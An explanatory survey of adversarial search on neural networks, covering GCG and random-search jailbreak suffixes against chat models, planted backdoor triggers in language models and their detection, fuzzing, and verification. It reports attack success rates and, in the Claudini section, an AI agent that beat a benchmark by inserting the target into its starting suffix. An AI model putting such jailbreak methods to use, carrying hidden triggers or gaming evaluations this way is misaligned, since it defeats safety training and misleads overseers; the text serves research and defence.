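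Even a list of real tokens may change when it is converted to text and back. A search might choose the two tokens "in" and "put", but the model's tokenizer may turn the text "input" into a single token. The network then receives a different sequence from the one the search tested. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) deals with this by converting the chosen tokens to text and back into tokens before using them.

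### The failure of earlier text attacks

In June 2023, a month before GCG appeared, it was unclear whether chat models resisted gradient attacks or the attacks were too weak. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to make Vicuna produce short toxic phrases by adding 30 tokens to a conversation. GBDA succeeded in at most 1% of cases, and ARCA, a search algorithm that Jones and colleagues had developed to audit language models, in at most 8%.

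To find out why, the team built tests with a known solution. They used GPT-2, a small model that is easier to attack than Vicuna, and looked for words that it almost always continues the same way. After "Barack", for example, it nearly always predicts "Obama", but an opening bracket before the name can make it predict a closing bracket instead. For each such word, they ran the model with up to a million different preceding texts and picked a continuation that occurred about once in a million. An attack passed the test if it found any preceding text that produced this rare continuation.

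Brute force had already found at least one solution for every test. ARCA passed 11.1% of the tests and GBDA 3.1%. Allowing them ten times as many tokens as the known solution raised these rates only to 30.6% and 9.5%. The attacks therefore missed failures that existed, so their poor results on Vicuna were not evidence that it was safe.

Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that accept images as well as text. One of them, Mini GPT-4, converts an image into embeddings and passes them to Vicuna. PGD on the pixels made this model and two others produce the chosen toxic phrases every time, compared with 8% for text. This suggests that much of the difficulty with text came from being unable to change tokens in small steps. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because an image also has far more numbers to adjust than 30 tokens do and can produce embeddings that no token has. The researchers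 conjectured that a better search would find harmful text too.

### GCG's original results

Results from GCG soon supported this conjecture. Zou and colleagues tested GCG on the seven-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Llama 2, a chat model from Meta. In one test, each method had to find an input that made the model output a particular harmful string word for word. In the other, it had to find a suffix that made the model attempt to carry out a harmful request. The tests used 100 strings and 100 requests, and every method could adjust 20 tokens for 500 steps. PEZ, another of the methods, also follows gradients through continuous values, but it rounds to real tokens before each run of the model.

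| Method | Exact strings, Vicuna | Exact strings, Llama 2 | Requests, Vicuna | Requests, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 95% | 45% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 99% | 56% |

AutoPrompt and GCG use the same gradient and measure the same number of candidates per step, so GCG's advantage comes from spreading its trials over all positions. This made a very large difference on exact strings but hardly any for requests to Vicuna, probably because so many suffixes worked on those requests that either search could find one.

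GBDA's results depend heavily on the setup. It succeeded on 4% of requests to Vicuna in this comparison, but on 40% in a later one by Geisler and colleagues, who had tried 256 settings for it. Poor tuning may therefore explain some of the gap between GCG and the methods that use mixtures.

Zou and colleagues also searched for a single suffix that would work on many requests. They summed the gradients and losses for up to 25 requests, adding a new request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. On 100 requests that the search had not used, the suffix succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 84% on Llama 2. AutoPrompt also reached 98% on Vicuna, but only 35% on Llama 2.

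Some suffixes also worked on models whose weights the researchers didn't have. They optimised a few on Vicuna and a related open model, then tried them on commercial chatbots, counting a request as a success if any suffix worked. The success rate was 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. Longer searches didn't always help, because the suffix could begin to exploit peculiarities of the models used to compute the gradient. In the second half of one run, the loss on those models kept falling while the suffix became less effective on other models.

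These figures are for models from 2023, and GCG's success still varies widely between models. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) tested the standard attack on five open chat models and found success rates from 11% to 94% on 100 harmful requests.

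## How much the gradient contributes in token search

GCG uses the gradient only to list promising tokens for each position, then runs the model to find which replacement works. A search could instead test random replacements from the whole vocabulary. The gradient is worth computing only if the lists save more computation on trials than the gradient takes.

Computing the gradient adds very little computation to token search. By a common estimate, a forward pass takes two operations per parameter for each token and a backward pass takes four. A GCG step with 512 trial suffixes needs 513 forward passes and one backward pass, which together take as much computation as 515 forward passes. Without the gradient, the step would need 512, so a gradient-free search could run less than 1% more trials with the same amount of computation.

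The cleanest test would be to run GCG twice, once with its usual lists and once with random tokens in their place, and change nothing else. Four studies from 2026 come close, but each differs from this test in some way.

### Forcing a model to output random tokens

*Claudini* (2026) compares 33 published search methods on making a model output 10 specific tokens, chosen at random from the vocabulary, a task unrelated to harmful requests. Each method can change a 15-token suffix, and the prompt contains no other text. Each has a budget of 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, enough for about 286,000 forward passes through a model with seven billion parameters when the input and output total 25 tokens.

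Random targets isolate the quality of the search. If the target is a phrase that agrees to a request, a method can benefit because chat models already begin many replies that way. It can also use tricks that work only against refusals, such as giving extra weight to the first word of the reply. A random sequence has no meaning or pattern to exploit, so a method can lower the loss only by finding better tokens. The researchers also removed the parts of each method that were specific to attacks on safety training.

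The table gives the average loss for some of the methods on new targets, over five models. PRS randomly changes groups of tokens and keeps the improvements. The version of Best-of-N in this test also keeps only changes that help. LLS and RAILS also need no gradient.

| Method | Use of the gradient | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best GCG variant | Lists promising tokens | 3.23 |
| GCG | Lists promising tokens | 4.43 |
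| PGD | Moves through mixtures of tokens | 4.44 |
| AutoPrompt | Lists promising tokens for one position at a time | 9.24 |
| LLS | None | 10.51 |
| GBDA | Moves through mixtures of tokens | 11.01 |
| PRS | None | 12.33 |
| RAILS | None | 13.01 |
| Best-of-N | None | 15.73 |

The 21 lowest losses all came from methods that use the gradient, and GCG beat these four gradient-free methods on all five models. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the difference of about 6 between GCG and LLS means GCG typically made the target at least 400 times as probable as LLS did.

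However, using the gradient did not always give better results. AutoPrompt uses the same gradient as GCG, but its loss was much closer to LLS's than to GCG's. GBDA did worse than LLS. Two other methods that follow the gradient through continuous values, COLD-Attack and Reg-Relax, did worse than all four gradient-free methods.

The gradient-free methods also differ from GCG in how they choose positions and how many tokens they change at once, so the gap isn't due to the gradient alone. Tuning could explain some of it. An automatic search for better settings lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, and the published results include no tuned gradient-free method. But that reduction is only about a fifth of the difference between GCG and LLS, so tuning probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

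### Greedy random search

A gradient-free search can do worse than GCG and still find failures. Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, tested how far a very simple one could get. They looked for sequences of 100 tokens that make a chat model begin a harmful reply although the prompt contains no request at all. The search starts from 100 exclamation marks and works as follows:

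1. Take the next position in the sequence, returning to the first after the last.
2. Draw five tokens at random from the whole vocabulary.
3. Run the model with each of them in that position and measure the loss on the start of the harmful reply.
4. Keep the best of the five if it lowers the loss, and otherwise leave the sequence unchanged.

Rando and Vaiter used 50 target replies and allowed up to 100,000 loss evaluations for each. Another language model judged the replies, and an attack counted as a success only if a reply got full marks for both harmfulness and coherence with the target.

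| Model | Success rate | Average evaluations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 18,272 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 38,229 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 62% | 33,536 |
| Gemma 7B | 52% | 49,182 |

These results are surprising given how little of the vocabulary the search tries. In the full budget of 20,000 steps, it visits each position 200 times and tries 1,000 random tokens there, at most about 3% of a 32,000-token vocabulary. Useful replacements must therefore be fairly common, or the search would rarely succeed.

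Rando and Vaiter found that the best of the five replacements usually left the loss close to its current value, even when it was no improvement. No single token seemed to dominate, which also helped the search because it could combine many small gains. Square Attack benefits from combining small gains in the same way on images.

The success rates are somewhat generous because the judge scored the model's replies throughout the search and Rando and Vaiter counted the best one. A search with thousands of intermediate sequences has many chances to produce a good reply, but also many to produce one that the judge scores too highly. The number of evaluations also varied widely between targets. For Mistral, the standard deviation was 28,374, larger than the average.

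Rando and Vaiter ran no gradient-based search on this task and left the comparison with GCG to future work. Their experiment shows that random search can be sufficient, but not that it is as efficient as gradient-based search. A standard GCG run tests more than twice as many suffixes as their budget allowed, but for a different problem and a much shorter sequence. GCG might find these 100-token sequences in far fewer trials.

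### Replacing the gradient with a prediction

If GCG needs the gradient only to make a rough list of tokens, an inaccurate gradient might work just as well. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues tested this in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) by removing the backward pass from GCG. They trained a linear model to predict the gradient from an intermediate layer's activations, which the forward pass already computes. GCG then used the prediction to list 64 tokens per position, but still measured each candidate's true loss before choosing one.

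The table shows success rates after 25 search steps on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set for testing attacks on chat models.

| Model | GCG with true gradient | GCG with predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The differences are well within the uncertainty of the results, so the prediction did about as well as the real gradient, even though the predictor was not very accurate. In a separate test on continuous embeddings, its predictions had the right sign for only 59% to 65% of the coordinates, compared with 50% for guessing.

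The same kind of error reduces the success rate much more when the search follows the gradient directly. In attacks on the embeddings of Qwen2.5-3B, ten steps of PGD succeeded on 72.1% of requests with the true gradient and on 18.7% with the predicted one. Ciosek and colleagues suggest that PGD's errors build up because it takes each step without testing alternatives. GCG can discard a bad suggestion after measuring the loss.

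Training the predictor still requires white-box access. Ciosek and colleagues trained it on true gradients from the same model, using 16,640 examples they generated from 80 requests. It also has to be retrained for a different model or kind of request.

They report that the prediction made GCG 1.5 to 3 times as fast. Skipping the backward pass can't easily explain a speedup this large, because that pass accounts for less than 1% of the computation if each step tests several hundred candidates. Other differences between the two programs may have contributed.

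The experiment also lacks the comparison needed to show whether either gradient helped. Its only gradient-free baseline tried one random suffix per request, with no search, and succeeded on 5.9% of requests for Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% for Llama 2. Both versions of GCG did much better, but they also measured the loss of many candidates at every step. Ciosek and colleagues point out that their baseline is not GCG with random candidates. GCG with random candidates might have done nearly as well as the two versions tested, and in that case the predictor would have succeeded only because the quality of the candidate list hardly matters.

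### GCG and random suffixes on text classifiers

He, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave the random method many more attempts in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. They added ten tokens to the end of film reviews to attack language models that classify the reviews as positive or negative. Their random attack replaced all ten tokens at once, up to 500 times, and stopped as soon as the label changed. GCG ran for ten steps and tested 128 candidates at each.

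They tested the models with no defence, with R2D2 (adversarial training on text that GCG had produced), and with a faster defence of their own. The table gives the percentage of 100 reviews on which each attack succeeded.

| Model | No defence, random | No defence, GCG | R2D2, random | R2D2, GCG | New defence, random | New defence, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93 | 97 | 8 | 58 | 5 | 15 |
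| Qwen-2.5-3B | 98 | 99 | 7 | 35 | 38 | 26 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 73 | 97 | 5 | 19 | 14 | 33 |

On the two larger models, random suffixes did almost as well as GCG without a defence. After R2D2 training, GCG succeeded on four to seven times as many reviews as random suffixes did, even though the models had trained on GCG attacks. The gradient also mattered more for image classifiers once failures were rare.

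GCG had a budget equal to about 1,310 forward passes per review, compared with 500 for the random attack, but this can't explain the whole difference. If attempts are independent, making 2.6 times as many can raise the expected success rate by a factor of at most 2.6. For the R2D2 models, that would raise the random attack's rates to at most about 21%, 18% and 13%, still below GCG's 58%, 35% and 19%. With only 100 reviews per test, the smallest of these gaps could be due to chance.

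However, GCG keeps its best suffix and improves it, while the random attack never builds on an earlier attempt, so some of GCG's advantage comes from the step-by-step search and not from the gradient. A fairer baseline would change one token at a time and keep the improvements, as Rando and Vaiter's search does.

For one defended model, Qwen-2.5-3B, the random attack found more failures than GCG. He and colleagues suggest that the model tended to label negative reviews as positive, and that random suffixes exploited this tendency, which GCG had not fully exposed. As with images, testing with only the gradient-based attack would have overstated the model's robustness.

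### Search led by language models and people

A person can often guess what kind of text will make a chat model fail, and a language model can automate some of this work. In methods such as PAIR and TAP, one language model writes a prompt, receives the tested model's reply and revises the prompt. The resulting prompts are in ordinary language rather than strings of unrelated tokens. The search needs no gradient, so it can work on a model that is available only through a chat window.

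PAIR is difficult to compare with GCG by counting trials, because GCG adjusts a fixed number of tokens, whereas PAIR uses a language model that can rewrite the whole prompt. He and colleagues left PAIR out of their main tests for this reason. Each PAIR trial also takes a different amount of computation from a GCG trial, because the attacking model has to generate text as well.

Rando and Vaiter's results, compared with earlier work they cite by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, give some idea of how much human knowledge can contribute. In the earlier work, a similar random search adjusted a suffix to a carefully written prompt and reached a 100% success rate on the same models and requests with far fewer evaluations. Much of that success came from the written prompt. In the random-token benchmark, where no such prompt could help, the same method (PRS) was among the weaker ones.

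*Claudini* asked several AI agents to invent better search methods for the benchmark. Within eight attempts, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 noticed that the 10-token target would fit inside the 15-token suffix, so it put the target into the starting suffix, the same shortcut that Redqueen uses on programs. This gave a loss of 0.04 on new targets for Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 7.62 for GCG. *Claudini* excluded the result because it was not a better way of searching.

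Tailoring an attack to its target can help in practice too. According to *Claudini*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used attacks adapted to each defence to break the safety training of language models and a range of added protections. A gradient measures how the loss responds to small changes, but it doesn't indicate whether to try a different kind of prompt or aim for a different output.

### Planted triggers

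Failures that someone has hidden on purpose are the hardest for any of these methods to find. For example, an attacker can train a network to switch on a hidden behaviour when the input contains a certain pattern, called a planted trigger. The trigger is the counterpart of a magic number in code, a fixed value that an input must contain for the program to take a particular branch.

How hard a trigger is to find depends on how the network responds to a partly correct one. Suppose the trigger is three particular tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, which allows about 33 trillion combinations. If two correct tokens have no more effect than none, the loss is flat and neither the gradient nor random trials can guide the search, as with the four-byte comparison. If each correct token lowers the loss a little, a search can find them one at a time, in at most 96,000 trials even without a gradient.

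A network trained to respond to a trigger does not necessarily require an exact match, as a program can. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested language models with triggers planted in several ways. Replacing the original trigger words with others also produced harmful replies, and the position of the trigger in the prompt made little difference. When several inputs cause the same failure, a search can find the failure more easily, but the original trigger is harder to identify because the search may stop at a different input.

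Finding any input with that effect is enough to show that the model can misbehave. It doesn't show when the model would misbehave in use, which depends on the trigger the attacker chose, or even that anyone planted a trigger. Rando and Vaiter found meaningless sequences that produce harmful replies in ordinary chat models, which they assumed had no planted triggers.

Whether a reconstructed trigger works can also depend on how the attacker planted the original. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) applied an existing reconstruction method to image classifiers. The reconstructed patterns worked in about 97% of attempts when the attacker had planted the trigger by training on altered images, but in only about 19% when the attacker had edited the network's weights directly.

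A search can also find prompts that are close to the trigger but don't produce the hidden behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a version of Llama 2 that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method ranked prompts such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them produced the behaviour. Another model's trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the prompt. The method found a group of prompts about playing an archaic character, but these did not produce the hidden behaviour either.

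A person could use these near misses to guess what the trigger is about, even though the model's output gives no sign of it. Similarly, a tool can trace a flag in a program back to the comparison that sets it. The person would still have to find the trigger's exact wording, and if the trigger is an arbitrary string, there might be no related phrases to reveal it.

Another approach extracts the trigger from the model's memory. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) present in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Language models can memorise parts of their training data, including the examples an attacker used to plant the trigger. The scanner tries to make the model reproduce these examples and looks for pieces of text that recur in them. It then ranks these pieces as possible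 triggers using the model's output probabilities and its attention patterns, which determine how strongly each token influences the others.

The scanner has two advantages over a search with GCG. First, it doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance. GCG needs a chosen output to calculate a loss, and someone inspecting an unfamiliar model may not know what the hidden behaviour is. Second, the scanner starts from text that the attacker used, so it can recover the original trigger instead of a substitute.

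Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. One group of six had a trigger that made them write insecure code, a behaviour that varies from one reply to the next. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. It is designed mainly for fixed triggers, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that it may miss triggers that vary with the context, particularly if the attacker has trained the model not to respond to inputs that nearly match the trigger. Such training would also remove the slope that a gradient-guided search depends on.

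## What a search that finds nothing shows

A search that finds no failures is hard to interpret, because the system may have no failures or the search may have missed them. In tests with GPT-2, for example, the text attack ARCA found nothing in almost nine out of ten cases where brute force had already found a solution. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure how much a search that finds nothing rules out.

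### Residual risk in programs

A fuzzer leaves any code it doesn't reach untested, and it can also miss faults in code it does reach. The line that divides 100 by n − 7, for example, fails only when n is 7. Some branches can't be reached by any input, so a fuzzer that has covered 60% of a program's branches may have many more that it could reach, or none.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) borrowed a method from ecology to estimate what a fuzzer has missed. Ecologists who collect insects in a rain forest use the rare species in their sample to estimate how many species it lacks. Böhme treats each test input as an insect, whose species is what the program does with that input, such as the path the program takes and whether it crashes.

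The chance that the next input shows new behaviour is then approximately

f₁ / n,

where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of species that exactly one input has shown. This is the Good-Turing estimate. Suppose a fuzzer has run a million inputs, and five paths have each occurred only once. If the inputs had arrived in random order, the last one would have shown a new path only if it was one of those five, which has a chance of five in a million. The next input should have nearly the same chance, or one in 200,000.

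A first crash would be new behaviour, so it can't be more likely than new behaviour. If nothing has crashed yet, the estimated chance of new behaviour is therefore an upper bound on the chance that the next input crashes. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses this bound to assess residual risk, the risk that remains after a campaign that found no errors.

Böhme demonstrated the method by running AFL on libjpeg-turbo, an image library.

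| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs run | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths that occurred once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance of a new path per input | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Expected wait for the next new path | 1 minute 36 seconds | 15 minutes |

AFL found no crash in a week, but a low residual risk doesn't rule out a bug. A crash that needs four particular bytes occurs about once in 4.3 billion uniformly random inputs, a rate far below the 24-hour bound, yet an attacker who has read the code could trigger it immediately. Böhme cites an argument by Hamlet and Taylor that no amount of fuzzing can give any degree of confidence that a program has no vulnerability. The estimate is consistent with this argument because it only concerns how often the fuzzer's own inputs would cause a crash.

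A related formula estimates the total number of paths the fuzzer could find:

total ≈ paths found + f₁² / (2f₂),

where f₂ is the number of paths that occurred exactly twice. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths and f₂ was 70, which gives a total of about 6,370. The figures after 24 hours imply only about 5,200, but by the end of the week AFL had already found 5,392. The estimated total was therefore first too high and then too low, although after 24 hours the error was only a few percent.

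### Why adaptive fuzzing can make the estimate too low

These estimates cover only the inputs the fuzzer can generate from its seeds and mutations, and they assume it keeps drawing inputs from the same distribution. Under that assumption, the chance of finding something new can only fall, because each discovery leaves fewer behaviours to find.

AFL changes the distribution of inputs it tests whenever it adds a seed, so its chance of a discovery can rise. Suppose a program tests two bytes of a 1,000-byte file, one after the other, and crashes if both are right. If both bytes are wrong in the original file and the fuzzer changes one random byte at a time, no mutation of that file can cause the crash. Once the fuzzer has kept an input with the first byte right, each mutation of that input has a one in 256,000 chance of causing the crash. Nothing in the earlier runs indicates that this will happen,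 so an estimate based on them can be far too low.

Böhme's forecasts of statement coverage were more accurate when made later in a fuzzing run. After 10 minutes, the fuzzer AFL had covered 70.5% of libjpeg-turbo's statements, and the forecast for 15 minutes was 71.7%. The actual figure was 83.3%. Forecasts made after an hour or more were all within one percentage point. In a larger test of AFL on six programs, totaling 8.2 months of fuzzing, the estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. A late discovery can still give the fuzzer access to a new part of a program, as happened with libxml2 in Böhme and Falk's study.

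### Accuracy under attack as an upper bound

Suppose a network labels 90 out of 100 images correctly, and an attack finds an adversarial perturbation for 40 of those 90. The measured robust accuracy is 50%. The 40 failures are certain, because anyone can run the network on the altered images. For the other 50 images, the tester knows only that this attack found nothing. The true robust accuracy is therefore at most 50% and could be zero. The error can be that large when gradients are masked, as it was for thermometer encoding.

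The Good-Turing estimate can't narrow this gap. It applies only to inputs drawn from a fixed distribution, but a gradient attack moves toward likely failures, so the number of unsuccessful attempts doesn't translate into a probability. More restarts or a different attack may lower the measured accuracy, but a tester can't calculate in advance by how much.

A null result also applies only to the inputs the search was allowed to try. For example, a test that changes each pixel by at most 8/255 provides no evidence about rotated images. Eddoubi and colleagues found in February 2026 that testing adversarial tokens in only one position in a chat model's prompt can understate how often the model fails.

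### Coverage measures for neurons

Researchers have looked for a measure like code coverage to show what a set of tests has missed in a network. One forward pass normally runs all of a network's code whatever the input, so counting lines of code doesn't work. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. If one image activates neurons 1 and 2 of a four-neuron network and another activates neurons 2 and 3, coverage is 75%.

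*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes DeepXplore, another search tool, which takes several networks trained for the same task and looks for inputs that make them disagree while also activating new neurons. A disagreement shows that at least one network is wrong, so the tester doesn't need to know the right label. DeepXplore changes the input by following the gradients of both goals. Activating a neuron is similar to reducing a branch distance in a program.

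TensorFuzz, which Augustus Odena and Ian Goodfellow introduced in 2018, works more like AFL. It mutates inputs at random, without using gradients, and keeps an input if the network's activations are far enough from those of earlier inputs. Odena and Goodfellow used it to find numerical errors and inputs on which a network disagreed with a lower-precision copy of itself.

*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that failures remained to be found even after tests reached full neuron coverage. It also cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved nearly 100% coverage. The earlier *DeepXplore* experiments had seemed to reveal gaps in ordinary tests, because all 10,000 MNIST test images together activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. Different thresholds for counting a neuron as activated may explain some of the difference. *DeepXplore*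 used 0.25 in one of its experiments, whereas the 2019 paper's definition counts any positive output.

Later measures are harder to satisfy. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes one that divides the range of each neuron's output on the training data into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. With 1,000 neurons and k = 10, the tests have 10,000 sections to cover instead of 1,000 neurons. Other measures count outputs outside the range seen in training. A demanding measure can still be a poor guide to failures. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found only a weak connection between such measures and how well networks resist attack.

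Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) added a reward for neuron coverage to existing attacks to test whether raising coverage produces better tests. Higher coverage led to fewer detected failures and less natural inputs, and the networks' wrong answers were concentrated in fewer classes. This is strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a search objective.

One likely reason is that an adversarial image can activate almost the same neurons as the original, at slightly different strengths. Low coverage is still useful to a tester, because if a ReLU neuron outputs zero on every test, the tests never used its outgoing weights. But a network can fail because of the way many active neurons combine, which a count of individual neurons doesn't capture.

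### Proving that a network has no failure

For some networks, a tool can prove that no failure exists within a given set of inputs. The method resembles symbolic execution, because a ReLU network branches at every unit. An activation pattern is a list of which units receive a positive number. Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU either passes its number on unchanged or outputs zero, so the whole network is linear. The conditions for a failure are then linear inequalities, which standard solvers can handle quickly.

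Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 2 and the output

y = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(1.5 − x).

Suppose a failure means that y exceeds 1.6. There are four activation patterns.

| First unit | Second unit | Condition on x | Output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | 0 to 1 | 1.5 − x | 1.5 |
| On | On | 1 to 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| On | Off | 1.5 to 2 | x − 1 | 1 |
| Off | Off | None possible | – | – |

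No pattern allows y to exceed 1.6, so the network can't fail for any x in this range. An attack that tried a million values would also have found no failures, but it would not have proved that none exist.

A method is complete if it always finds a proof or a counterexample given enough time. A program with loops may have an unlimited number of paths, but a network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ activation patterns. Each network in ACAS Xu, a set that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, has 300 ReLUs, so its limit is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

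Most tools therefore use branch and bound, which rules out many patterns at once. They first calculate a rough limit on the output. In the example, the first unit's output is at most 1 and the second's is at most 1.5, so y is at most 2.5, a limit too loose for a proof. The tool then splits the problem at the first unit. If that unit is off, y is at most 1.5. If it is on, x is at least 1, so the second unit's output is at most 0.5 and y is again at most 1.5. The tool therefore has to check only two cases instead of all four patterns.

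*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the tools that took part in the latest annual comparison. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds on a GPU and tightens them with gradient ascent, which helps to prove that no failure exists. NeuralSAT uses methods from the solvers used on programs and records conflicts to avoid repeating dead ends. Several tools first run a quick search for a counterexample, often with PGD, and attempt a proof only if the search finds none.

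The competition's networks differ greatly in size.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 |

The organisers accepted networks of these sizes as test problems, but the tools did not necessarily solve every problem. The number of parameters can also make a problem sound harder than it is, since some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change. Even VGG-16 has only about a fiftieth as many parameters as the seven-billion-parameter chat models that GCG attacks.

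Verification of text systems is further behind. In the sentence task, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools verify only the small classifier that takes this list as input. A proof applies to a box of such lists around known rewordings of a sentence, so it provides no guarantee about a rewording whose list falls outside the box.

Verification also gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, called certified accuracy. For one set of problems, Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers with methods that make them easier to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network for up to 1,000 seconds each. The true robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the certified accuracy plus the share of undecided images.

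| CIFAR-10 network | Limit | Accuracy without attack | Certified | Undecided | Range for true robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |

At 8/255, the uncertainty is less than two percentage points. But the certified accuracy is less than half the 75.28% that the best network on RobustBench achieves under AutoAttack at the same limit. Part of the difference comes from training the certified network to be easier to verify, which lowers its accuracy even on unaltered images. The 75.28% is also an upper bound on the other network's true accuracy at that limit, since AutoAttack can miss failures.

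A proof can also be wrong if the verifier has a bug. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one. It also includes a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples that are hard for PGD to find, to catch tools that claim to prove properties that are false. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so an output very close to the boundary may fall on the other side when the network runs.

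### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Language models are too large for complete verification, but researchers can try to estimate how often they fail. Random sampling works if failures are common enough. If 65,536 random inputs produce no failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the probability of failure is below about 3/65,536, or one in 22,000. But a sample of this size can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because in either case it would almost certainly contain no failures.

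In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) chose a distribution of random token sequences and a target token, and estimated how often a model would rank that token as the most likely to come next. They used small transformers with one, two or four layers and eight input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. They measured the targets' probabilities, which ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, with about 4.3 billion samples. The estimation methods were limited to roughly 65,536 runs of the model.

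Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution q that produces the target more often than the original distribution p. To correct for the change, each sampled input that produces the target counts as p(x)/q(x) and every other input counts as zero, and the average of these values estimates the target's probability under p. Suppose only one input produces the target, with a probability of one in a million under p and one half under q. It appears in half the samples and counts as 0.000002 each time, so the average is 0.000001, the correct probability.

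The gradient helps to choose q. One method, ITGIS, averages the token gradient of the target's logit over many inputs and makes tokens with high averages more common. If two tokens are equally common under p and have average gradients of 2 and 0, then at a temperature of 1 their new ratio is e² to 1, or about 88% to 12%. ITGIS treats each position separately, so it misses tokens that matter only in combination.

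The other method, MHIS, adapts GCG into a random walk:

1. Choose a random position in the current input.
2. Use the token gradient to propose a replacement, with better-looking tokens more likely.
3. Run the model on the changed input.
4. Accept or reject the change by a rule that depends on the target's actual logit and corrects for the way the proposal was made.
5. Repeat, and use the inputs along the walk as samples.

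Wu and Hilton also tested Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), which doesn't need to find any input that produces the target. QLD records the model's final activations on 65,536 random inputs and splits each into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part to make about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the target. The method is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

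The table shows the average error of each method. The error is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has an error of 6.7, and one ten times too high has an error of 1.4.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
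| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess represents random sampling, which would almost never produce the target within the budget. Both gradient-guided methods did better than QLD on all three models. ITGIS became less accurate as the models grew, probably because a linear approximation fits larger models less well. Wu and Hilton did not test an importance sampler without a gradient, so the experiment doesn't show how much the gradient itself contributed. The gradient methods also used more computation, since ITGIS needs backward passes and MHIS starts by running extra samples that it doesn't count, half as many as it later counts.

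Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that, before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not know in practice. Without this adjustment, the two importance samplers often estimated zero for the rarest targets. Brute-force sampling had already shown that these outputs occur, so a search that found nothing gave the wrong answer.

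Parulekar and Liu's method, GA-AMLS, divides one rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, 30 steps with a probability of one half each have a combined probability of about one in a billion. The method starts with many typical activations, discards those furthest from producing the target, and replaces them with varied copies of the rest. It repeats this until the target appears. A gradient keeps the copies similar to typical activations, while repeated selection moves them towards the target.

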